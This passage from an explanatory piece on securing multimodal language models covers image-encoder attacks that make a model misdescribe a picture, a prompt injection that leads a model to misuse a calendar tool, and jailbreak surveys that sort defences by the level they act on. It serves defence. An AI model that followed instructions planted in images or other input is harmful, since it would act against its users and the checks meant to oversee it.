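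A filter that checks replies for harmful content could catch the forbidden answer but would not block the false description "dog". The developer needs a more robust encoder or an independent check of what the picture shows to defend against that attack. The calendar attack may involve no harmful words either, but the developer can stop it by requiring the user's approval before the model uses the tool. Approval would work equally well if the attacker had written the instruction on the picture by hand.

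For prompt injections, Jain and colleagues also recommend separating trusted instructions from untrusted data, such as text read from a picture. They expect this to help only partly against attacks on a model's internal representations. How well a defense works therefore depends on how the attacker delivers the instruction as well as on the attacker's goal.

The jailbreak survey by Liu and colleagues connects access to defence more directly. It sorts both attacks and defences by whether they act on the input, the encoder, the whole generative model or the output. This helps a developer see where an attack enters, but the best defence may be at another level. For example, Jailbreak in Pieces acts on the encoder, but the researchers who developed it thought that checking replies would be easier than making the encoder robust.

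A developer rarely knows the attacker's goal when a picture arrives. *Evolving Safety Landscape* argues that defences can't assume which input is compromised or what kind of threat it carries. But developers know what their product can do and which of its parts are public. A service that only captions photographs has no calendar to protect. An agent that reads email and books travel needs limits on its actions, even if all its weights are secret.
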